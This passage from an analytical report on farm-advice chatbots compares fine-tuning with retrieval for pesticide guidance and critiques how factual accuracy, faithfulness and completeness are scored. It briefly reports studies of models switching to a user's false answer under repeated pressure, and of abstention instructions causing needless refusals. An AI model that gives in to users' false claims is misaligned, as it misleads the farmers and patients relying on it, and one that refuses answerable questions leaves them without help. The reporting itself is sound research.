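A lookup can return a record's identifier along with its text, so a reviewer can see who approved the fact and when. A fine-tuned model doesn't link its answers to source records. A program could search for the stored fact closest to an answer, but a close match would not prove that the answer came from that fact. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method but recommends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for disease-control guidance and safety standards, because answers from the model's weights alone may be obsolete or unsupported.

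Withdrawn advice is also harder to remove from a trained model than from a store. Retraining makes the model less likely to give the old advice but cannot guarantee that the advice is gone, especially if it was also in the original training data. Singh and colleagues propose a compromise for future work, in which the fine-tuned model handles stable farming principles and a search supplies anything that changes quickly.

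RAG costs less to set up than fine-tuning but more per request. At the prices that Sturm and colleagues list, preparing the car manuals for search costs about two cents. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the training questions costs about $13, and hosting the result costs another $1.70 an hour. Because the model has to read the fetched passages, each RAG request costs about half a cent, compared with a tenth of a cent for the fine-tuned model, excluding training and hosting.

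Sturm and colleagues then include the cost of human work. If nobody retries a failed question, the expected cost of getting a correct answer is

G + V + H × (1 − S)

where G is the price of the request, V is the cost of having a person check the answer, H is the cost of finding the answer by hand, and S is the share of answers that are correct. They set V at 10 cents and H at $1. On these figures, RAG's higher price per request pays for itself if it gets even one more answer in 250 right. Their full formula also allows for retries, and in one set-up the unadapted model cost $1.43 per correct answer, which is more than doing the whole job by hand.

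The formula assumes that a user can recognise a wrong answer with ten cents' worth of effort. A farmer often cannot, and a wrong dose may cost far more than a dollar. Both points strengthen the case for paying for accuracy.

Singh and colleagues recommend their approach for places with poor connectivity because it needs no search infrastructure. But their best-performing models run on OpenAI's servers, so a phone can't use them offline. The fact store is about five megabytes of plain text, which a phone could search by keyword without a language model. An open model small enough for a phone would take up far more space, and the only small open model the team fine-tuned, the Llama model, barely improved.

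### Rephrased questions and different kinds of error

Farmers ask the same thing in many ways, and a model's recall can depend on the wording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that models had answered correctly and reworded them without changing the meaning. After one rewording, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 4.5% to 9.9% of them wrong, depending on the question set and the rewording program. With five rewordings, it got at least one version wrong for 12% to 26% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 23% to 55% wrong after a single rewording. Yu and colleagues trained their rewording program to expose errors, so ordinary variation in wording should cause fewer. They also found that models became more reliable when trained on the reworded questions.

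The rest of the conversation can also change the answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) had a simulated user insist on a false answer up to four times, after a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. Llama 3.2 3B switched to the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. Of the eight small models the team ran locally, even the most resistant switched on about half. A farmer who misremembers a dose could have the same effect on a fact stage that receives the whole conversation, but could not change a stored record by disputing it.

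Lookup can fail when a misspelt product name or a dialect word matches the wrong record. It then usually returns a correct fact about something else, such as the dose for another crop. Recall can instead give the right crop, pest and product with the wrong number, such as a dose of 5 ml for imidacloprid when the verified figure is 0.5 ml. The lookup error is easier to catch if the record names its crop, because a program can compare that name with the question. Catching the recall error requires comparing the dose with the verified figure.

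Digital Green could make that comparison before the stitching layer runs. Because the model's output is structured, a program could search the store for each fact, replace those it finds with the approved text, and discard the rest. This would restore the guarantee that every fact comes from the store, but the system would then need a lookup anyway.

### Questions the store does not cover

A similarity search ranks every fact in the store, so one always comes first, even if the question is about a crop the store does not include. The search can return nothing only if the designers set a minimum score. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) set one in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* by testing the search on questions with known sources. They chose the score that 90% of the correct passages exceeded and discarded anything below it.

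The results depended on how well the search worked. On a set of expert questions, discarding low-scoring passages raised the share of answers consistent with the reference from 53.0% to 59.5%. On one set of financial questions, it lowered the share from 65.3% to 49.7%, because the search did not reliably give correct passages high scores. For about 39% of those financial questions, no passage scored high enough to keep. A system that abstained in those cases would have declined many questions it could have answered.

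A crop filter like the one Reza and colleagues tested is therefore a useful addition to a score. It would remove a stored fact about maize from the results for a sorghum question, however similar the fact and the question were. A misspelling or missing label can still hide a stored fact, so a system that finds nothing should say that it found no verified advice, not that none exists.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is avoidable, because a system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This is right, but farmers do not choose their questions from a fixed list. The system has to match each farmer's message to a stored question, and it can pick the wrong one even if it then copies the answer perfectly.

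A model fresh from its original training has no such protection. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Doses for minor crops probably behave similarly, since they are hard to infer from other facts and few texts mention them. However, the theorem can't be used to judge how well Digital Green's fine-tuning worked, because it subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the minimum error rate, where N is the number of training examples. For 9,572 pairs the correction is 0.92, which leaves a minimum close to zero.

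Further training can make guessing worse or better, depending on what it rewards. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always pays. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

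p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A team that considers a wrong dose 19 times as bad as a right dose is good should therefore set t at 95%.

In Digital Green's published training method, every training question comes with facts, the target output favours exact values, and the paper describes no examples where the correct output is an empty list. Gekhman and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples. A model trained only to give exact doses will probably give one for a sorghum pest that its training never covered.

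### Refusing, labelling or passing the question on

Training can teach a model to abstain. In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all the unknown training examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to 36 and wrong answers from 57 to 22. The model avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost, which is worthwhile for questions about pesticide doses. Accuracy on the answered questions stayed at 61.8% after 50 epochs, so this training prevented much of the damage from unknown facts.

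Some refusals are unnecessary. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was inadequate stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini from giving any unsupported answers, but both also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. A refusal can do harm too, since a farmer whose crop is under attack may guess a dose or rely on the pesticide seller.

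The system could instead answer and warn that the advice is unverified. This may be reasonable for composting or plant spacing, where a mistake is usually less dangerous. For a pesticide dose, the warning is a poor safeguard because the farmer may ignore it and act on the number, or the system may cut it when shortening the reply to fit a text message.

Passing the question to a person is safer if someone qualified can reply in time, but such people are scarce. Singh and colleagues note that many developing regions have more than 1,000 farmers for every extension worker. If Farmer.Chat had passed on 10% of its 1.5 million queries, people would have had to answer 150,000 of them. At Sturm and colleagues' figure of a dollar per answer, that would have cost $150,000.

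The choice should therefore depend on what is missing. If the store has no verified dose, product approval or waiting period, the system should withhold that advice and pass the question to an expert. It can still give verified advice that does not depend on the missing fact, such as how to identify the pest. If no expert is available, it should tell the farmer and give them a local contact. Once an expert answers, the team can add the answer to the store for the next farmer who asks.

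## Accuracy, faithfulness and completeness, and how each is measured

A dose can be right in the fact store and still reach the farmer wrong, or not at all. A team therefore has to score both the facts that the fact stage produces and the reply that the stitching layer writes from them. Singh and colleagues score facts by comparing them with the golden facts for the same question:

fact recall = golden facts that appear in the output ÷ all golden facts

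fact precision = output facts that match a golden fact ÷ all facts in the output

Recall measures completeness. Precision measures accuracy, with the expert's answer standing in for the truth. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If the expert listed five facts and the output contains one of them and nothing else, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

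The same formulas work for the finished reply. Two more fractions compare the reply with the facts that the stitching layer received:

faithfulness = statements in the reply that the supplied facts support ÷ all statements in the reply

coverage = supplied facts that appear in the reply ÷ all supplied facts

### A worked example

Suppose an expert's answer to the planthopper question contains five facts. The fact stage supplies four of them and one that isn't in the expert's answer. The stitching layer then drops one fact and adds a claim that the fact stage didn't supply.

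| Fact or claim | Expert's answer | Fact stage | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imidacloprid at 0.5 ml per litre | yes | yes | yes |
| Spray at the base of the plants | yes | yes | yes |
| Spray in the cool of the day | yes | yes | yes |
| No harvest for 14 days | yes | yes | no |
| Wear gloves and a mask | yes | no | no |
| Store pesticides away from children | no | yes | yes |
| Neem oil is an alternative | no | no | yes |

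Recall and precision are both 4/5 for the fact stage and fall to 3/5 for the reply. Faithfulness is 4/5 because the supplied facts support everything in the reply except the neem oil, and coverage is 4/5 because the reply omits only the harvest interval.

All four scores would be the same if the reply had kept the harvest interval and dropped the advice to spray in the cool of the day, although omitting the harvest interval is probably much more dangerous. If the reply had dropped the storage advice instead, faithfulness and coverage would still be 4/5, but recall and precision would have stayed at 4/5 too. Multiplying the recall of the fact stage by coverage therefore doesn't give the recall of the reply. The product is 16/25 whichever fact is dropped, but the reply's recall is 4/5 if it drops the storage advice and 3/5 if it drops either of the other two. The team has to compare the finished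 reply with the expert's facts directly.

The missing gloves and mask do not affect faithfulness or coverage, because the stitching layer never received that fact. A false fact in the input does not lower either measure. Replacing the storage advice with a false claim that rain just after spraying makes no difference would leave every score in the example unchanged. Faithfulness is still worth measuring, because it separates the stitching layer's mistakes from those made at earlier stages.

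A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025) tested models on four kinds of factual task in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Gemini 3 Pro was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but worse at keeping to a supplied document (69.0% against 74.2%). Its higher overall score (68.8% against 62.1%) could mislead someone choosing a model for the stitching layer. Singh and colleagues cite the 68.8% as a score for keeping to documents, but it is the average of all four tasks.

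### DG-Eval's three levels

Digital Green's evaluation method, DG-Eval, has three levels. The first scores an answer without comparing it to a reference. It measures specificity by looking for seven features: an instruction, a named crop or product, a place, a time, a quantity, a condition or comparison, and a reason why the practice works. It also has GPT-4o rate six aspects of the conversation from 1 to 5, including style, practicality and safety. A high score at this level is not evidence that the advice is right, because a wrong dose is as specific as the right one.

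The second level is relevance. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer asks how to control aphids in mustard and gets general advice on growing mustard, which scores low. The prompt for this level also includes agreement with the expert's facts as a criterion, so the relevance score partly measures accuracy.

At the third level, a model splits both the answer and the expert's answer into atomic facts, and DG-Eval calculates recall, precision and F1. The splitting prompt excludes greetings, opinions and disclaimers such as advice to consult an expert. The stitching layer added a sentence about the extension officer to the planthopper reply, but because of this exclusion, it would probably not lower the reply's precision.

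This level also checks for contradictions. The prompt tells a model to put each fact into common units and identify its subject, property, numbers, timing, method and polarity (whether it says to do something or not to). The model then applies these rules:

- Opposite instructions about the same thing are a high-grade contradiction.
- Numeric ranges that do not overlap are also high-grade, and ranges that overlap by less than half are medium.
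- Quantities that differ by more than a factor of two are medium to high.
- Different methods for the same goal do not contradict each other, and neither do facts about different nutrients or different scales of farming.

The grades are a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. Two exact doses overlap only if they are identical, so when the reference is 0.5 ml, a literal reading gives 0.55 ml and 5 ml the same grade. The prompt defines the grades as levels of confidence, but its worked example uses them as levels of severity. In their results, Singh and colleagues define high severity as a dose more than twice the recommended one, which is a more useful threshold.

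The rule on methods is sensible, since picking insects off by hand and spraying them may both be good advice. But it could also allow a banned pesticide as an alternative method. The check only compares claims with the expert's facts, so it would not flag the false claim about rain if the expert had not mentioned rain. It would also miss the lost harvest interval in the worked example, because leaving out a fact does not contradict it.

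### How close a match has to be

Recall and precision depend on a model deciding whether two differently worded facts mean the same thing. DG-Eval prompts the model to report no match if its confidence is below 0.7. In one of the prompt's examples, the expert's fact is a first urea dose of 60 kg per hectare, 21 days after transplanting. A version that gives the same amount "three weeks" after transplanting matches, but "apply urea after transplanting" does not.

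Another, much more lenient example treats "sow wheat in November" as equivalent to "plant wheat during late autumn". A farmer could reasonably take late autumn to include early December. Sowing that late could reduce the yield, but DG-Eval would still count the fact as correctly delivered. The vague version raises both recall and precision, so F1 doesn't reflect the problem. Advice on sowing, spraying and harvesting is most likely to be affected, because timing is often its main content. Harvest timing had the lowest average F1 of the five topics that Singh and colleagues analysed, at 44.6%, and the share of usable advice could be even lower.

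Requiring identical wording would be worse, because it would reject "three weeks" for "21 days". A better method would let the model match the crop, product and action, and then have ordinary code compare the numbers and dates. An agronomist could set the tolerance for each fact. For example, a sowing date might have a window of two weeks, while a harvest interval could be longer than the reference but never shorter.

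Singh and colleagues report no human check of the matches. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human annotators on answers to questions about images. The judge found 78% of the contradictions that the annotators found, and the annotators agreed with 63% of those it reported. An error rate like that matters little when two systems differ by 20 points, but a lot when they differ by two or three.

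### Wikipedia, retrieved text and web search

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) also splits answers into claims, but checks them against Wikipedia. It calculates the share of claims in short biographies that are supported, leaving out questions the model declined to answer. The score measures only precision, so it doesn't penalize omissions. The paper gives the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she was restored to the line of succession.

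RAGAS (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) checks an answer against the text that a RAG system retrieved. Its faithfulness score is the fraction defined above, with the retrieved text in place of the supplied facts, and it requires no expert answer. When human annotators chose the more faithful of two answers, its scores matched their choice in 95% of pairs. This was a fairly easy test, because a model had written one answer in each pair without seeing the source.

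SAFE, a method from 2024, has a model check each claim through several web searches. Singh and colleagues report that it agreed with human annotators 72% of the time at a twentieth of the cost. They did not use it, because the best advice for specialised fields is often not on the public web.

SAFE does include a measure of completeness. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, give the formula as

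recall up to K = the smaller of S/K and 1

where S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is the number expected of a full one. *FactCorrector* (2026) still uses this measure. It is a poor fit for safety advice because any K true claims will do. With K set at 5, a reply containing five true statements about rice would get full marks even if it left out the dose. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also object that SAFE sets K from the typical length of models' own answers. They extract a list of reference facts from retrieved documents instead, which is close to DG-Eval's approach but without the experts.

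Singh and colleagues ran FActScore and RAGAS on their farm test set, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini:

| Measure | Checks answers against | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RAGAS | retrieved text | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DG-Eval precision | expert facts | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DG-Eval recall | expert facts | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| DG-Eval F1 | expert facts | 0.37 | 0.52 |

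The paper offers two explanations for the falls in FActScore and RAGAS scores. One is that FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, which has little specialised farming knowledge, and RAGAS measures agreement with retrieved documents, so neither tool can detect that answers have moved closer to what agronomists say. The other is that the fine-tuned model makes more claims that general sources cannot verify. Both could be true, because Wikipedia would not support a claim about the dose of a product approved in Bihar, whether the dose was correct or invented.

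The comparison is also uneven, because FActScore and RAGAS faithfulness measure only whether claims are supported, while F1 also depends on recall. F1 rose only because recall nearly doubled, while precision against the expert facts fell by 11 points. By all three measures (FActScore, RAGAS faithfulness and precision), a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's claims had support, so the scores do not show that Wikipedia concealed an improvement in accuracy. The RAGAS figures are also hard to interpret, because the fact stage fetches no documents and the paper does not explain which ones the tool used.

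The choice of source can have a larger effect than any of these changes in FActScore or RAGAS. Marinescu and colleagues had one model answer 200 history questions and scored the answers with FActScore's method. The same answers, checked by the same model, scored 0.69 against Wikipedia and 0.82 against Google results. In medicine, Huang and colleagues let the evaluator choose between a model's own knowledge, a selected set of reference texts and a medical search index. For a pesticide dose, the source should be the official label or an agronomist's record.

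### Why an unmatched fact may be true

In the worked example, the storage advice is good but lowers precision because the expert did not include it. Precision measures agreement with one expert's answer, and no expert lists every true and useful fact, so it is not strictly the measure of correctness that Singh and colleagues describe.

Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, all from a search-based system. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true. The remaining ten included five subjective statements, three annotation mistakes and one case where Wikipedia was wrong.

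Newer tools therefore use three labels: supported, contradicted and undecided. Marinescu and colleagues applied their method to biographies with about 30 claims each and typically found 19 supported, two contradicted and nine undecided. Jafari and colleagues also found far more unsupported than contradicted claims in every model they tested. Digital Green's results fit this pattern. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's facts had no match, but the checker found only about three contradictions in the full system's answers to 200 pesticide questions.

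During testing, an agronomist should read a sample of the undecided claims, add the correct ones to the reference and count the wrong ones as errors. In live use, a system should not send a farmer an undecided dose. Faithfulness needs a stricter standard because the stitching layer has instructions to add nothing. Adding neem oil to the advice breaks those instructions even if the neem oil would work.

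### How an average can conceal a dangerous error

FActScore and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, give every fact equal weight. If nine of the ten facts in a reply are right, precision is 90%, whether the wrong one is a storage tip or a dose ten times too high. The penalty for an error also depends on how the reply is split into claims. Two methods that Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) tested in *WILDCLAIMS* extracted averages of 4.1 and 12.0 claims per reply from the same chatbot replies. At those averages, one false claim would lower precision by about 24 percentage points with the first method and 8 with the second.

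Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much one crucial error or omission affects a score. They took answers to 6,733 questions and made two versions of each, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For questions with a single right answer, falsifying that information lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%, and removing it barely changed the score, which was then 82.8%.

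Their alternative has a model label the claims vital to the question, then flags any reply in which a vital claim lacks support. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified replies, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. Some of those may have contained real errors, but a team would struggle to investigate nearly half of all ordinary replies. Omissions were harder to detect. The share of replies that appeared to lack a vital fact rose from 54.3% to 68.1% after the key information was removed.

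Jafari and colleagues weight recall by importance. A model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings together determine the weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered ÷ total weight of all reference facts

If the dose and the harvest interval in the worked example each have a weight of 2, and the other three expert facts a weight of 1, the reply scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had dropped the advice about the cool of the day instead of the harvest interval, it would have scored 5/7, or 0.71. Plain recall is 0.6 in both cases. But these weights reflect importance to the answer, not danger to the user. A model might give the harvest interval a low weight because the farmer only asked what to spray. For safety advice, experts should set the weights according to the harm that an error or omission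 could do.

Weighted recall is still an average, so a reply can make up for a missing warning by including other facts. The image task in Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark is stricter. Human annotators mark the essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers at least half of them and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on coverage in 67.7% of its answers, on contradictions in 58.8%, and on both in 46.9%. Even this standard is too loose for pesticide advice, because an answer can pass while leaving out half of the essential facts.

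An average recall of 50% over many questions could mean that every farmer gets half the facts they need, or that half the farmers get all of them and the rest get none. Alongside the averages, a team should report how many replies it tested and how many contain at least one dangerous error or lack an essential warning. If a team tests 200 replies and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 1,500 dangerous replies to 100,000 pesticide questions.

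## How separation compares with direct generation

Singh and colleagues tested their models on 1,197 farmers' questions kept out of training. Ten models without farm training answered directly, alongside fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 8B, and all received the same prompt. The team compared each model's facts with those in the experts' answers. The table gives the main results in per cent. "Mixed" training data combines expert-corrected answers with synthetic material.

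| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6 | 62.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 28.5 | 64.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2 | 64.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1 | 56.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4 | 94.2 | 23.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 18.7 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, expert data | 15.1 | 84.3 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o, expert data | 51.1 | 52.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini, expert data | 50.3 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
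| GPT-4o Mini, 42,000 mixed | 39.3 | 54.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini, 62,000 mixed | 23.6 | 54.9 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini, 130,000 mixed | 43.8 | 66.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, 130,000 mixed | 58.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

With this many questions, GPT-4o Mini's higher recall and lower precision after training on expert data are both unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o trained on the largest set had the best F1, but it missed about four in ten of the experts' facts, and nearly half of the facts it gave didn't match any of theirs.

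Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, came within four points of the trained GPT-4o Mini without any farm training. Singh and colleagues give more weight to the low scores of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 235B, which they take as a sign that size cannot replace training on local facts. But those two models scored only 50% and 56% for relevance, while every other untrained model scored at least 90%. Both often seem to have missed the question, and Singh and colleagues concede that the prompt may not have suited them. Training also lowered GPT-4o Mini's relevance score from 94.4% to 87.5%.

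Llama 3 8B had the highest precision of all because it gave so few facts, and training did little to change that.

### Missing facts and extra facts

Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they consider it riskier to omit a safety precaution or a dose than to include a slightly imprecise recommendation. That compares a serious omission with a trivial addition. Including a dose ten times too high would be riskier than omitting a tip on plant spacing.

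Based on the averages, plain GPT-4o Mini gives about 2.6 of every ten facts in an expert's answer, plus 1.5 that match none of the expert's facts. The version trained on expert data gives 5.0, plus 4.4 unmatched facts. Training therefore adds about 2.4 expert facts and 3.0 unmatched ones. That is worthwhile only if an unmatched fact does, on average, less than about four fifths as much harm as a missing one. These figures are approximate. They imply that the trained model gives more than twice as many facts as the plain one, while Singh and colleagues put the increase at about 40%.

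The condition probably holds on average, since many unmatched facts are sound advice that the expert happened not to list, but an average is weak evidence about the worst cases. A farmer who gets no dose can see that it is missing and ask again, but has no way to notice a wrong dose or an omitted harvest interval. The claim that recall matters more is therefore reasonable for warnings but wrong for doses, where omitting the figure is safer than giving a false one.

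The trade-off may also be avoidable. GPT-4o Mini trained on 130,000 mixed examples beat the plain model on both recall and precision. For every ten expert facts, it included about two thirds of a fact less than the version trained on expert data alone, but it also included about two fewer unmatched facts. The two versions have nearly the same F1, but the mixed-data version seems the better choice for pesticide questions because it includes fewer unmatched facts, unless the expert facts it leaves out are mostly warnings.

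### Training data, crops and cost

Adding synthetic training examples made the model worse at 42,000 examples and worse again at 62,000, where its F1 of 33.0% was below that of the model with no farm training. Singh and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of synthetic data pulls the model away from how experts answer, and that at 130,000 examples the volume makes up for the noise. They did not test this explanation. They also report only one result for each size, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the variation.

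The team used 211 test questions to compare results by crop and topic. Average F1 ranged from 44.6% for harvest timing to 61.1% for irrigation by topic, and from 47.1% for vegetables to 58.5% for maize by crop. Singh and colleagues attribute the harvest result to weather, crop variety and market conditions, which fixed facts capture poorly. But harvest timing for maize scored 64.3%, among the best results, and the average is low mainly because vegetables scored 22.7%. Their other explanation, limited training data on vegetables, fits this pattern better. Each combination of crop and topic had only about 11 questions, so a few odd answers could noticeably change any of these figures.

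Singh and colleagues also report an 85% cost saving from using fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini instead of GPT-4. By their figures, plain GPT-4o Mini costs the same as the fine-tuned version, so the saving comes from using a smaller model. Fine-tuning adds 14.6 points of F1 at the same cost. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 39.1% at about 0.4% of GPT-4's cost, assuming a rented processor at $2 an hour.

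These estimates assume one 200-token prompt and one 500-token reply (a token is a word or part of a word). Singh and colleagues do not mention the cost of the second call, to the stitching model, but it is probably low because the stitching models they tried are small. The estimates also leave out the experts' time, which is a much larger cost. At ten minutes an answer, correcting 11,966 answers would take about 2,000 hours. A team that built a searchable store from the same answers would also have to pay for that work.

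### Expert preferences and pesticide errors

Four agronomists compared answers from plain and fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned model's answer on 203 of 308 questions (65.9%). Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 61% and 71%. The experts had to choose one answer even if they saw no difference. Each question went to only one expert, so the study can't measure how often they would have agreed.

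The experts judged completeness among other things, and the fine-tuned model gives more facts, so the result partly reflects the same gain in recall. Singh and colleagues do not say whether the fine-tuned model's facts went through the stitching layer before the experts read them, or whether these four agronomists were the same four reviewers who had corrected the training answers. If they were, they may have chosen answers that resembled their own.

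The test on 200 pesticide questions used the full system, including the stitching layer. The system contradicted the experts' facts at a rate of 1.4%, according to the checker, compared with 3.2% for the baselines, or about three cases versus six. If the two systems were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would still appear about half the time. A test with a good chance of detecting a real difference between 1.4% and 3.2% would need roughly 1,100 questions per system. Singh and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it is too weak to show that the two-stage system is safer. The contradiction rates also don't count missing warnings.

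### What Digital Green's experiment leaves open

The experiment changed two things at once. The baselines had no expert training and wrote their answers in one step, while Digital Green's system had expert training and a separate writing stage.

| | One model writes the reply | Facts first, then the reply |
|---|---|---|
| No expert training | tested | not tested |
| Expert training | not tested | tested |

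To measure what separation contributes, Singh and colleagues would need to fine-tune a model on the experts' full answers and let it write replies directly. If that model also covered half of the expert facts, the gain would come from the expert data rather than from separation. The opposite test would have GPT-4o Mini, without fine-tuning, list facts and pass them to the stitching layer. The team also gives no recall figures from before and after stitching, so readers can't tell whether facts are lost in the rewriting.

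Changing the prompt might have produced some of the improvement without training. Plain GPT-4o Mini gave about four facts for every ten in the expert's answer, and training taught the model to write longer lists in the experts' style. Asking the plain model for nine specific facts, with doses and dates, would have shown how much of the gain came from length alone.

The study also has no RAG baseline, although the version of Farmer.Chat that farmers already use could have served as one, since it fetches passages from Digital Green's own extension documents. Singh and colleagues list a comparison with RAG as future work.

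### One call or two

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), engineers at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, compared the two approaches more directly. They gave GPT-5 a detailed request for a software project plan. In one set-up, the model wrote the plan straight from the request. In the other, a first call extracted the facts from the request and a second call wrote the plan from those facts alone. They ran both set-ups 100 times and had GPT-5 judge each pair of plans. It rated the two-step plan better in 34 pairs, equal in 25 and worse in 41.

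A split of 34 to 41 could easily be chance, but the team found a clear pattern in the worse plans. The extraction call kept the named components of the software but dropped requirements that applied to the whole project, such as monitoring, documentation and security. The writing call never received those requirements, so it could not restore them. When the team also gave the writing call the original request, the two-step plan won eight of ten runs and lost one.

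In another of their tests, four calls in sequence diagnosed a computer failure, ranked its severity, planned the repair and wrote the report. The sequence beat a single call in 80 of 100 runs and lost in one. Each call received the original description of the failure and the earlier results, so no information could be lost between calls.

These tests are weak evidence of whether the responses were true, because the model judged its own work and each comparison repeated a single task. Still, they help explain why other two-step systems did better. In the sleep-tracking system of Cheng, Han and Sun, program code supplied calculations that the writing model would often have got wrong. Freeman and colleagues' extraction step added no information and could lose some. A separate fact stage is useful when it gives the writing model something it lacks, such as a dose that an agronomist has checked.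 Even then, the writing model should see the user's whole question. Digital Green's stitching layer apparently sees it, because one sample reply names the planthopper, which the facts printed with that reply don't mention.

Freeman and colleagues got their most consistent result by supplying better facts in a single model call. They asked GPT-5 to diagnose an air-conditioning fault from raw sensor readings, then asked again with notes on what each part does, its normal range and what happens if it fails. GPT-5 rated the answer with notes better in all 100 runs. That answer's greater length may have influenced the ratings, but a person who reviewed 20 of the runs agreed that its diagnoses were more useful.

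### Health chatbots with vetted sources

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested how a chatbot's source affects hallucinations. They built six chatbots to answer questions about cancer. Each used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 with the reviewed pages of Japan's National Cancer Center, Google results, or no added source. They asked 62 questions in Japanese, half of which the reviewed pages covered. A clinician checked every answer and took doubtful cases to a senior physician. Invented names, false statements and unsupported claims that could cause medical harm counted as hallucinations.

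| Source and model | Covered: answered, of 31 | Covered: hallucinations | Not covered: answered, of 31 | Not covered: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed pages, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewed pages, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

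On questions the reviewed pages covered, GPT-4 would have served patients better with the pages than without a source. With the pages, it refused nine questions they could have answered, but its 22 answers were all free of hallucinations. Without a source, it gave 19 answers free of hallucinations and 12 that contained them. With only 22 answers, however, the true hallucination rate when using the pages could be as high as about 13%.

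Searching the open web with Google did not appear to make the chatbots' answers to uncovered questions safer. Nishisako and colleagues divide the number of hallucinations by all the questions, including those a chatbot refused, so frequent refusals lower a chatbot's rate. When only answered questions are counted, 17 of the Google chatbots' 38 answers to uncovered questions contained hallucinations (45%), compared with 21 of 62 from the chatbots with no source (34%). The chatbots answered different questions, so this does not prove that searching made the answers worse.

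Questions that the reviewed pages didn't cover all went unanswered, including some that had useful answers. For example, people asked whether garlic can treat cancer and which mushroom works best against it, and it would help them to hear that there is no good evidence that either works. Experts can verify a statement like that and add it to the store. Nishisako and colleagues similarly suggest a set of standard replies that explain when evidence is lacking.

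Some restricted systems still answer when their source doesn't cover the question. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), ChatGPT answered questions that patients had before consenting to treatment, either with or without a document of frequently asked questions. The document made the answers shorter, more accurate and more complete. Four of the five remaining hallucinations concerned matters missing from the document. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) describes other ways of handling such gaps. One version of the Woebot chatbot lets its language model fill them and then filters the reply, while TeaBot can abstain.

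Each of these chatbots used a single model to read the source and write the reply. The studies therefore support using checked sources but do not show whether a separate writing stage adds anything.

### A farming system with a numerical check

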